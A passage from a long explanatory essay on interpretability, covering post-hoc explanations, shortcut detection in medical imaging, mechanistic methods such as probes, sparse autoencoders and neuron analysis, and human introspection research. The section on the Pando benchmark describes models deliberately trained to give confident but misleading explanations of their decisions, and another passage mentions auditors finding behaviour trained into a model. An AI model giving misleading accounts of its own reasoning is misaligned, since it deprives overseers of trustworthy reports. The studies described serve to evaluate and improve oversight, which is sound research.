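Selbæk and Hammer think their results are some evidence against Rudin's case for interpretable models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the black boxes had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model fitted directly to the data and 0.895 for the predictions rebuilt from SHAP. A team could therefore keep the more accurate model and still learn nearly as much from its explanations. But the comparison also supports Rudin, because the additive model's curves describe it completely, while the SHAP curves miss about a fifth of the variation in the black box's output. They leave out the interactions between features, which probably account for much of the black box's 0.017 advantage in AUC, so people would get more accurate predictions without seeing much of what improves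 them.

### Looking for a shortcut nobody suspected

All these tests measure how well an explanation matches a model. Assessing the argument about accidental patterns requires a more practical test of whether the explanation would have alerted anyone to the beds near the nurses' station.

In an early example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell messages in a discussion group about atheism from messages in one about Christianity. It classified 94% of held-out messages correctly, but LIME's explanation listed words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. On websites about the two subjects, the program's accuracy was 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words did worse on held-out messages (88.6%)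 but better on the websites (69.0%). Other researchers had published classifiers for the same data without noticing the problem.

Ribeiro and colleagues also planted a shortcut by training a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Two of the ten were mistakes, a husky on snow and a wolf without it. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue. After seeing which patches LIME highlighted, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the background. This is a large change, but the two mistakes were already a strong hint, the students were answering the same questions for the second time, and snow is easy to see and name.

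Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a stricter test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training sets, they marked every image of one class with a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. A network counted as relying on the mark if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class. With normal networks, adding the mark had this effect less than 10% of the time.

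The researchers then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the mark. The table gives the similarity for images with a hospital tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1.

| Type of map | Bone age, network relies on the tag | Bone age, network ignores the tag | Dog breeds, network relies on the tag | Dog breeds, network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
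| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they often highlighted it almost as strongly when the network ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient highlighted the tag more strongly in the normal networks than in the ones that relied on it. A person who noticed the tag in such a map could hardly tell whether the network used it. None of the maps reliably revealed the blurred background.

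The study also tested a method that measures how much a network relies on a concept the user names. When someone named the mark, the method detected the tag and the stripes, with fewer false alarms, but it did not detect the blur. When nobody named the mark, the scores for the other concepts gave no sign of a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unsuspected shortcut by looking only at images without the mark, and concluded that the methods could not reliably reveal it. This is a hard version of the problem, because an engineer browsing the training data would probably find some marked images. Still, most of the maps from the shortcut networks differed noticeably from those of the normal networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) builds on such comparisons and argues that some explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. But a hospital that has only the flawed network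 has nothing to compare it with, and even if it had both, a difference between their maps wouldn't show which network is flawed.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a network that recognised dog breeds. Half the groups knew that the network might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

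| Explanation shown | Normal network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the shortcut network. Without a warning, the maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, which would not stop anyone from using the network.

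The difference from the discussion groups probably comes from the features. "Posting" is a word, so a reader who sees it at the top of a list can already tell what is wrong. A map of an X-ray shows only a place, and a reader is unlikely to guess that a slight blur there mattered. An explanation would also immediately expose the use of patient numbers, which predicted the diagnosis in a dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues mention. A model that used bed numbers would be equally easy to catch, but one that inferred the ward from the texture of an X-ray would be harder.

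### Explanations with a measured error

Supporters of post-hoc explanations can accept most of these results. In the 2024 workshop paper *Position*, Oh points out that scientists often learn from models they know to be simplified, and that people trust experts who partly reconstruct their reasons when explaining their own decisions. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can justify a belief if its limits are explicit and someone has tested it within them. This defence deliberately excludes methods that do no better than chance.

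Measuring an explanation's error can reveal what it leaves out. For the earlier applicant with a high income and a long tenure, a LIME-style weighted sum fitted to the four possible copies, all weighted equally, gives income and tenure 5 points each under both credit models. The sum fits the additive model perfectly, but for the all-or-nothing model it is off by 2.5 points on every copy and has an R² of 0.67. A reader who sees that figure knows that the two numbers are not the whole rule. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users this kind of estimate with each explanation.

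A good average fit can still hide a shortcut. Suppose 2% of X-rays show a chest tube, and a network raises its score by one standard deviation for each of them. An explanation that omits tubes loses only about 0.02 of R². If doctors plan to use the network on untreated patients with collapsed lungs, that omission matters more than everything else in the explanation. Evaluators therefore have to decide which cases and changes matter for the decision and measure the explanation's error on those.

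Some uses of a model don't require an explanation. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) argue in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* that astronomers can rely on opaque programs to reconstruct images from telescope data, provided that other methods independently check the results. A hospital can sometimes check a model's prediction with a laboratory test, but it can't check a prediction about the next ten years until those years have passed.

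An approximate explanation is most useful for suggesting what to test. If a saliency map highlights a marker in the corner of an X-ray, an engineer can swap the marker for another and measure the change in the score, as DeGrave and colleagues did. A false alarm wastes only a little time. A shortcut that the explanation misses is more serious, because nobody will think to run the experiment that would reveal it.

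## Reasons read from a network's internals

LIME, SHAP and heat maps describe a prediction in terms of the model's input, such as the words of a message or the pixels of an X-ray. A network computes thousands of intermediate quantities between the input and the prediction. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what these quantities represent and how the network combines them. A pattern that nobody can describe in terms of pixels might turn out to be a calculation with a few meaningful parts.

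### More concepts than neurons

The obvious parts of a network to examine are its *neurons*, individual units that each output one number, called an *activation*. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explains why examining neurons often disappointed researchers. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

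The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one concept, has been *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, nearly at right angles to the others. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, two neurons might represent two concepts along the diagonals between the neurons' axes, so that each neuron responds to both concepts.

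A space of 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 directions at exact right angles, but random directions are nearly at right angles to each other. The overlap between two of them (the cosine of the angle) is typically about 1/√1024, or 0.03. Suppose a network gives 100,000 concepts random directions, and an image contains 20 of them, each at strength 1. A later step that reads one concept's direction gets 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, plus interference from the others of about √20 × 0.03 ≈ 0.14, which is small enough to tell presence from absence. If the image contained 1,000 of the concepts, the interference would be about 1, as large as the signal. This scheme, called superposition, therefore works only if most concepts are absent from most inputs.

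### Probes

A *linear probe* tests whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers freeze the network, record its activations for many cases, and fit a weighted sum of those activations to a known property of each case. Banerjee and colleagues used this method to predict race from the vectors of a network trained to detect disease.

Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, applied probes to an earlier version of the tabular foundation model TabPFN-3. They gave it data in which the outcome was *a* × *b* + *c*. A probe could read the product *a* × *b* from the middle layers, but it faded in later layers as the final answer formed. The network therefore seems to compute this outcome in the same order a person would.

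The probes were less successful with the coefficients of a linear formula. A probe trained on many separate datasets performed poorly. When the researchers merged the datasets and added a feature that identified the formula, the probe worked. But a probe is itself a predictive model and can learn shortcuts, and the researchers suspect that this one was recognising which formula a case came from instead of reading the coefficients.

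A network can also carry information that it doesn't use. Suppose its last step computes a disease score *w* · *h* + *b* from the vector *h*, and a probe finds that race lies along a direction *d* of length 1. Removing *h*'s component along *d* lowers the score by (*h* · *d*) × (*w* · *d*). If *h* · *d* is 3 and *w* · *d* is 0.2, the score falls by 0.6, so the last step was using that component. If *w* · *d* is zero, the score doesn't change, however well the probe predicts race.

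This kind of experiment is an *ablation*. Researchers can also amplify a direction. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a public demonstration in which Anthropic set a chatbot's "Golden Gate Bridge" feature artificially high, and the chatbot kept mentioning the bridge. Such an experiment is much better evidence than a correlation, though an extreme setting may produce behaviour that never occurs in normal use.

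### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* draws up its own list. It is a small second network that takes an activation vector *h*, converts it into a much longer list of numbers *f*, and tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

*f* = max(0, *W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d

loss = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term of the loss penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises large totals in *f*, which pushes most of its entries to zero. Each column of *W*_d is a direction that should stand for one concept. Suppose the vector is (0.6, 0.8) and λ is 0.1. The autoencoder could build it from the two axes, with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 0.14. If it also has a direction that points along (0.6, 0.8), it can use that alone, with a strength of 1, for a penalty of 0.10. Training therefore favours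 directions that match common combinations.

People or language models then name each direction by looking at the cases that activate it most. The names can be wrong, and a low loss doesn't prove that the network uses those directions. Researchers have found features that look interpretable in language models with random weights, much as some heat maps look sensible for image networks with random weights.

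A *circuit* is a set of connected features that together produce some behaviour. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) describes one way to look for circuits in the small language model GPT-2. The method replaces each component with a *transcoder*, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the component's output from its input, and then traces which features feed into which.

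### Memorised cases and general rules

In 2023 Tom Henighan and colleagues at Anthropic showed what overfitting can look like inside a very small network. The network had to compress 10,000 features, nearly all of them zero in any one example, into two numbers and then reconstruct the features from those numbers. Because there were only two numbers, the researchers could plot the network's internal representations on a flat page.

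With only a few training examples, the network gave each example its own direction, as if a hospital's model had a direction for each past patient. The examples lay at the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions for the features were jumbled. With a very large training set, the features lay at the corners instead and the examples were jumbled. In between, neither the examples nor the features were neatly arranged, and the error on new examples peaked. These changes in arrangement are the internal counterpart of double descent.

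In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a network as it moved from one kind of solution to the other. Its task was addition that wraps around at 113, as hours do at 12, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got those pairs right but nearly all the others wrong. Thousands of training steps later, it began to get the others right too, a delayed improvement called *grokking*.

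The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it, the network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and then combines the two rotations. In effect it gives each possible answer *c* the score

Σ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where the sum runs over a few values of *k*, the number of marks that the hand moves on a dial of 113 for each step of 1. The right answer makes every cosine equal to 1. A single value of *k* would leave near-ties. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high moves the hand 112 marks, one short of a full circle, and scores 0.998. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so using both values gives it a total of about 0.01, against 2 for the right answer.

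Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights and removed the rotations to see whether accuracy fell. They then measured the two solutions, memorisation and the rotations, separately during training. At first the network only memorised. Next the rotations grew steadily stronger, but accuracy on new pairs stayed low because "noise" from the memorised answers drowned them out, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) puts it. Finally the memorised part faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of rotations to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights give some values of *k* a head start.

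So for part of the training, the model would have failed a held-out test even though its weights already contained most of a correct algorithm. A single network can also hold both a general rule and a pattern found only in its training sample, and examining its internals can separate them. But this example suits the method unusually well, because mathematicians already knew an exact solution for addition that wraps around. No such formula is known for predicting which patients will die of pneumonia.

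### Shorter proofs of accuracy

An explanation of a network's internals should make it easier to prove claims about the network's behaviour. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues tested this idea on small networks that find the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them.

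Someone who understands how the network works can write a shorter proof. The network gives most of its *attention*, the weight it puts on each part of the input, to the largest number, and then copies the number it attends to. A proof can check these two steps separately and assume the worst about the rest, which takes on the order of 64³ (about 262,000) checks instead of 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs needed more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful understanding gave a tighter guarantee.

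However, the shorter proofs usually guaranteed lower accuracy. The main obstacle was small leftover weights with no apparent structure, because a proof has to cover the case where they all push the score the wrong way. If 1,000 leftover terms can each change a score by 0.01 in either direction, their typical combined effect is about 0.3, but the proof has to allow for 10.

Unlike a held-out test, a guarantee of this kind covers every possible input, including those that become common after a distribution shift. But it requires an exact definition of the right answer. The largest of four numbers is easy to define, but a comparable proof about an X-ray network would need an equally exact definition of pneumonia in terms of pixels.

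### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) still found many human chess concepts in its activations. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that people didn't have.

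When AlphaZero chooses a move, it compares sequences of future moves. For each position, the researchers took the sequence it preferred and some that it rejected. They then searched for a direction *v* that separated them:

minimise Σ |*v*ᵢ| such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the rejected sequence. Minimising the sum keeps the direction simple.

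The researchers then filtered the directions found this way. They showed an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if the weaker version then did better on new positions of the same type. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because human games expressed them just as well, which left fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates.

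Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

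Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, this spread of gains and losses implies a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain could still be as much as 2.7 standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably real.

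The cause of the grandmasters' improvement is less certain because they were tested without a control. They may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, a possibility the researchers acknowledge, and they call the study a proof of concept. The experiment with the student network did include a control, and the network improved much less when it studied random positions from AlphaZero's games.

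The grandmasters learned from examples, as the ophthalmologists did with the retina, and never received a description of any concept. Single moves often have a reason that a person can check. In one puzzle, the grandmaster immediately put a bishop on a natural square, while AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move and then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakens the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. It is much harder to describe what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept, and the researchers say that their own description may not capture it. People can therefore learn to use an opaque pattern even when no one can state it as a reason.

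### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a case in which studying a model's internals did lead to a short statement of its reasons. Goodfire studied Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente had trained on human DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades detects Alzheimer's disease from the fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Its training data came from 81 people in Oxford, about half of whom had the disease.

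Probes showed that the model's activations encoded both the length of each DNA fragment and its *methylation*, a chemical marking that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. To find out which of these the classifier relied on, the team trained a sparse autoencoder and traced the predictions back to the autoencoder's features. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the team had expected methylation to dominate.

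They then built a logistic regression from fragment lengths alone. Seven measures of length in each of 354 genome regions gave 2,478 candidate features. The team drew 100 random resamples of the training patients and kept the 11 features that a selection program chose in at least 90 of them. They tested the resulting model on 25 people from a separate study.

| Features in the simple model | AUC on the separate study | 95% interval |
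|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

On Parkinson's disease data, the final model had an AUC of only 0.51, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general. With 25 test patients, though, the intervals are so wide that fragment length may not be better than methylation. Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way.

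The simple model can be read directly, so the reasons read from it are the ones that produce its predictions. Those reasons may not concern the disease, however. Goodfire warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected. For example, blood that stands too long before processing picks up longer fragments from broken white cells. If a clinic handled patients' samples differently from those of healthy volunteers, length would be a shortcut, like the beds near the nurses' station. But a laboratory can check for this problem by storing samples for different times before processing, an experiment it could not have designed while the pattern was still hidden among 7 billion weights.

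### Whether neurons were readable all along

Sparse autoencoders became popular because neurons seemed unreadable. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are mostly readable. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, had helped find the best-known example of superposition, in which a car concept in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. Cammarata now considers that interpretation a mistake. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

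Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately in the language model Qwen3-32B and estimates that about 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI counted at most 1.7% of neurons as interpretable. Part of the increase comes from better tools and newer models, and part comes from how a job is defined. One neuron responded first to "iy", later to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself". Cammarata sees this as one job that grew, but a stricter judge might count two. Cammarata says that the figure depends on such choices.

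Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report firmer measurements on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the main group of neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, but this task was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values simulated from the description, which undid 73% of the repairable damage.

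Shone and Dunlap (2026), from Anthropic's Fellows Program, reached similar conclusions in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron adds to the output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron fires on seemingly unrelated texts, about who wrote a Gospel and about the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but adds the name "John" in both cases. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do.

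However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* finds that in AlexNet, an older image network, neurons explain less and are harder for people to understand than the directions in which the activations vary most. AlexNet lacks the newer design features that Cammarata credits with making neurons readable, so both findings could be right.

Another challenge is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each *token* (a word or part of a word) to keep prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though these make up a smaller share of their total.

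| Family | Size, in weights | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

At ten words per neuron, a full account of one token from the largest Gemma model would take nearly three million words. The neuron findings support what Lipton calls decomposability, since each part has a plain meaning, but not simulatability, since nobody could work through the whole account. The account would resemble the thousand weak features with a label on each one. The labels would still help someone search for a suspicious part, such as a neuron for hospital markers in a network that is supposed to detect pneumonia.

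### Whether a large model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the whole project is a mistake. Like Sarkar, they say that an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to leave out most of a model whose weights fill terabytes. They add that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. They also say that the unusual cases a summary omits are often the dangerous ones.

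The argument is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against a short explanation of one skill. The classifier that detects Alzheimer's uses a model with 7 billion weights, but it may rely mostly on fragment length for this task. The team replaced it with a far smaller classifier, though they did not show that nothing was lost. The warning about unusual cases applies to the replacement too, because its 11 features may not reveal whether the full classifier treats some rare type of patient differently.

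Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. In a 2023 study, researchers spent months analysing the language model Chinchilla and found a group of neurons for a task, but those neurons explained less of the model's behaviour when the question format changed slightly. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a related concern about the newer neuron findings. The field set out to predict harmful behaviour in untested situations, and descriptions based on familiar text may not make that possible.

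The neuron findings address part of this complaint, but practical results remain mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviour deliberately trained into a model.

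Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team, which long tried to decompose models completely, now works mostly on more immediate uses, such as tracing the cause of a specific unwanted action. One reason is that models can increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. An example of the new approach is the team's tool in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), which identifies the concepts that a model is ready to put into words at a given moment, including some that never appear in its output. The tool leaves the much larger volume of other processing unexplained.

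### A test against simply asking

If a model can accurately state its own rule, there is no need to look inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure what internal methods add. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as the brand and colour of a car. Each copy followed a hidden decision tree that used one to four of the fields. A third of the copies also learned to explain their decisions correctly, a third learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong fields, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions.

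An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and had to predict the others. The table shows how often it was right.

| Extra information | Models with no trained explanation | Models that explain correctly | Models that explain misleadingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients for each field | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
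| Relevance patching (a refined gradient method) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

An honest explanation from the model helped more than any internal method, and a misleading one was worse than no explanation. Gradients helped in all three groups, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores that some methods gave each field. Gradient scores depended on whether the field affected the decision, but sparse autoencoder scores hardly did. An AI research agent tried 78 improvements over about 25 hours and raised the best result by only one or two points.

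Even the gains from gradients are modest compared with another baseline in the study. A simple program that searched for decision trees consistent with the ten examples, without access to the model's internals, scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5%. The program had the advantage of searching only trees, which was the correct form of the hidden rule, but that general information helped about as much as plain gradients did.

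The benchmark is artificial, with a small model and planted rules, and it predates most of the new work on neurons. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that do poorly on it are unlikely to succeed with real models, where the rules are messier and the features may have no names. That seems right for predicting decisions, which requires knowing the exact cut-offs as well as the fields.

An auditor can find a shortcut by learning which fields a model uses, without learning the exact rule. For example, an auditor who learns that a pneumonia model uses the bed number can object to it without knowing the cut-off. For the models with no trained explanation, the researchers also scored how well the agent named the fields behind the decisions, where 100% means it named all the right ones and no others. Relevance patching raised this score from 61.6% to 78.4%. For rules with four fields, it raised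 the score from 34.0% to 56.7%, while accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%.

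## Reasons stated by the predictor, and the limits of introspection

In the Pando benchmark, honest explanations from the models helped an observer more than any method of examining their internals. A stated reason can be right in two senses. It is *good* if it is true and supports the prediction, and *operative* if it actually produced the prediction. A doctor gives a good reason that is not operative if she says a patient is in danger because he is breathing fast, when it was the colour of his skin that alarmed her.

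The argument against opaque patterns assumes that people can tell by introspection which reason actually led to their prediction. Psychologists have tested this assumption with simple experiments.

### Stockings, detergents and swapped photographs

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a stall where 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

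In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. On average, learning the relevant pair raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

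Some of those explanations may have been correct. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" anyway, then about half of those who said it after learning the word pair would have done so without it. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people may often have been right to say something else mattered more, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics later objected to the statistics in some of the studies.

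Nisbett and Wilson's own theory is that people work out their reasons from general beliefs about what causes what, much as an outsider would. Their best evidence comes from 152 students who read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*. Some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had read a version without it predicted almost the same effect as its readers reported. An outsider could therefore have guessed what the readers reported. On this theory, a doctor who cites fast breathing as a sign of severe pneumonia will often be right about her own reasoning, but only because fast breathing is an obvious cause of concern.

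The studies can't show how often people are wrong in general, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected mistakes. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Nearly thirty years later, Johansson, Hall and colleagues remarked in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent research on consciousness, but that no experimental programme had continued its work.

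The same group had just published a way to catch individuals giving a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including swaps that people only later said they had noticed, the figure was no more than 26%. Unlimited time and two very different faces didn't help much.

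Explanations of the swapped photographs were as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some people mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others described the face they had chosen, for example by praising a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman, so some people still remembered a real reason. The experiment shows that listeners can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a false reason from a real one. It doesn't prove that people misdescribe their genuine choices, and choosing between two faces is a low-stakes decision.

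### The handwritten 2

People usually can't give any reason, even a false one, for how they recognise something. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, list perception among the processes inaccessible to consciousness. In a 2018 video, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, pointed out that nobody can explain exactly how they decide whether a handwritten digit is a 2. It seems unfair to demand a reason from a network if people accept one another's judgement without one.

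Jessica Hullman's *Not being able to say why you see a 2* quotes a reply by the statistician Keith O'Rourke. He accepts the observation, which he traces to the psychologist Herbert Simon, but rejects the conclusion that our inability to understand people is a reason to stop wanting to understand models. People are part of a reality that may always be too complex to understand fully, whereas a predictive model is an abstraction that somebody built. O'Rourke compares it to a triangle. Someone who understands triangles on a flat surface can navigate short distances, and someone who also understands triangles on a sphere can navigate long ones. Because navigators understand the abstraction, they know where it stops working.

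This is a good answer when Hinton's remark is used as an excuse, but it works best where a readable model is accurate enough. O'Rourke concedes that in some applications simple models have not yet matched the accuracy of black boxes. Hinton's example still refutes the stronger claim that a judgement without a stated reason never deserves trust. Everyone learns to read digits with constant correction, and anyone who doubts a particular 2 can look at it. A forecast of who will have a heart attack in the next ten years can't be checked by looking, and it isn't learned with constant correction.

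### When to trust a judgement without a reason

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, tried to identify more generally which unexplained judgements deserve trust. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement, and Klein had studied experts such as firefighters, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They agreed that the environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, and that the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn those cues through practice and good feedback. *Naturalistic Decision-making or Algorithmic Practice* (2009), a blog post about their article, adds that the feedback should be rapid.

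Nurses in a unit for newborns met both conditions. They could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, but at first they couldn't describe how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a range of cues. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and taught the cues to new staff. As with sex differences in the retina, the explanation came after the skill, but it was still worth finding because it could be taught.

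Stock pickers fail the first condition, because prices already reflect most of the useful public information. Long-term political forecasters fail it too, and did no better than untrained newspaper readers in a study that followed them for many years. Confidence doesn't make up for failing these conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt sure he could tell which candidates would make good officers, but training school results showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

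These conditions don't require the predictor to have a reason, so they can also apply to a neural network. A network trained on thousands of recorded outcomes has had plenty of feedback, but feedback can mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who was good at sensing which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so infected them himself. His predictions would have passed a test on held-out patients from his own ward. Experience can also stop being relevant, as when firefighters enter a skyscraper whose heat shielding has been damaged in an unfamiliar way. Opaque patterns are risky because of the same two weaknesses, misleading records and distribution shift.

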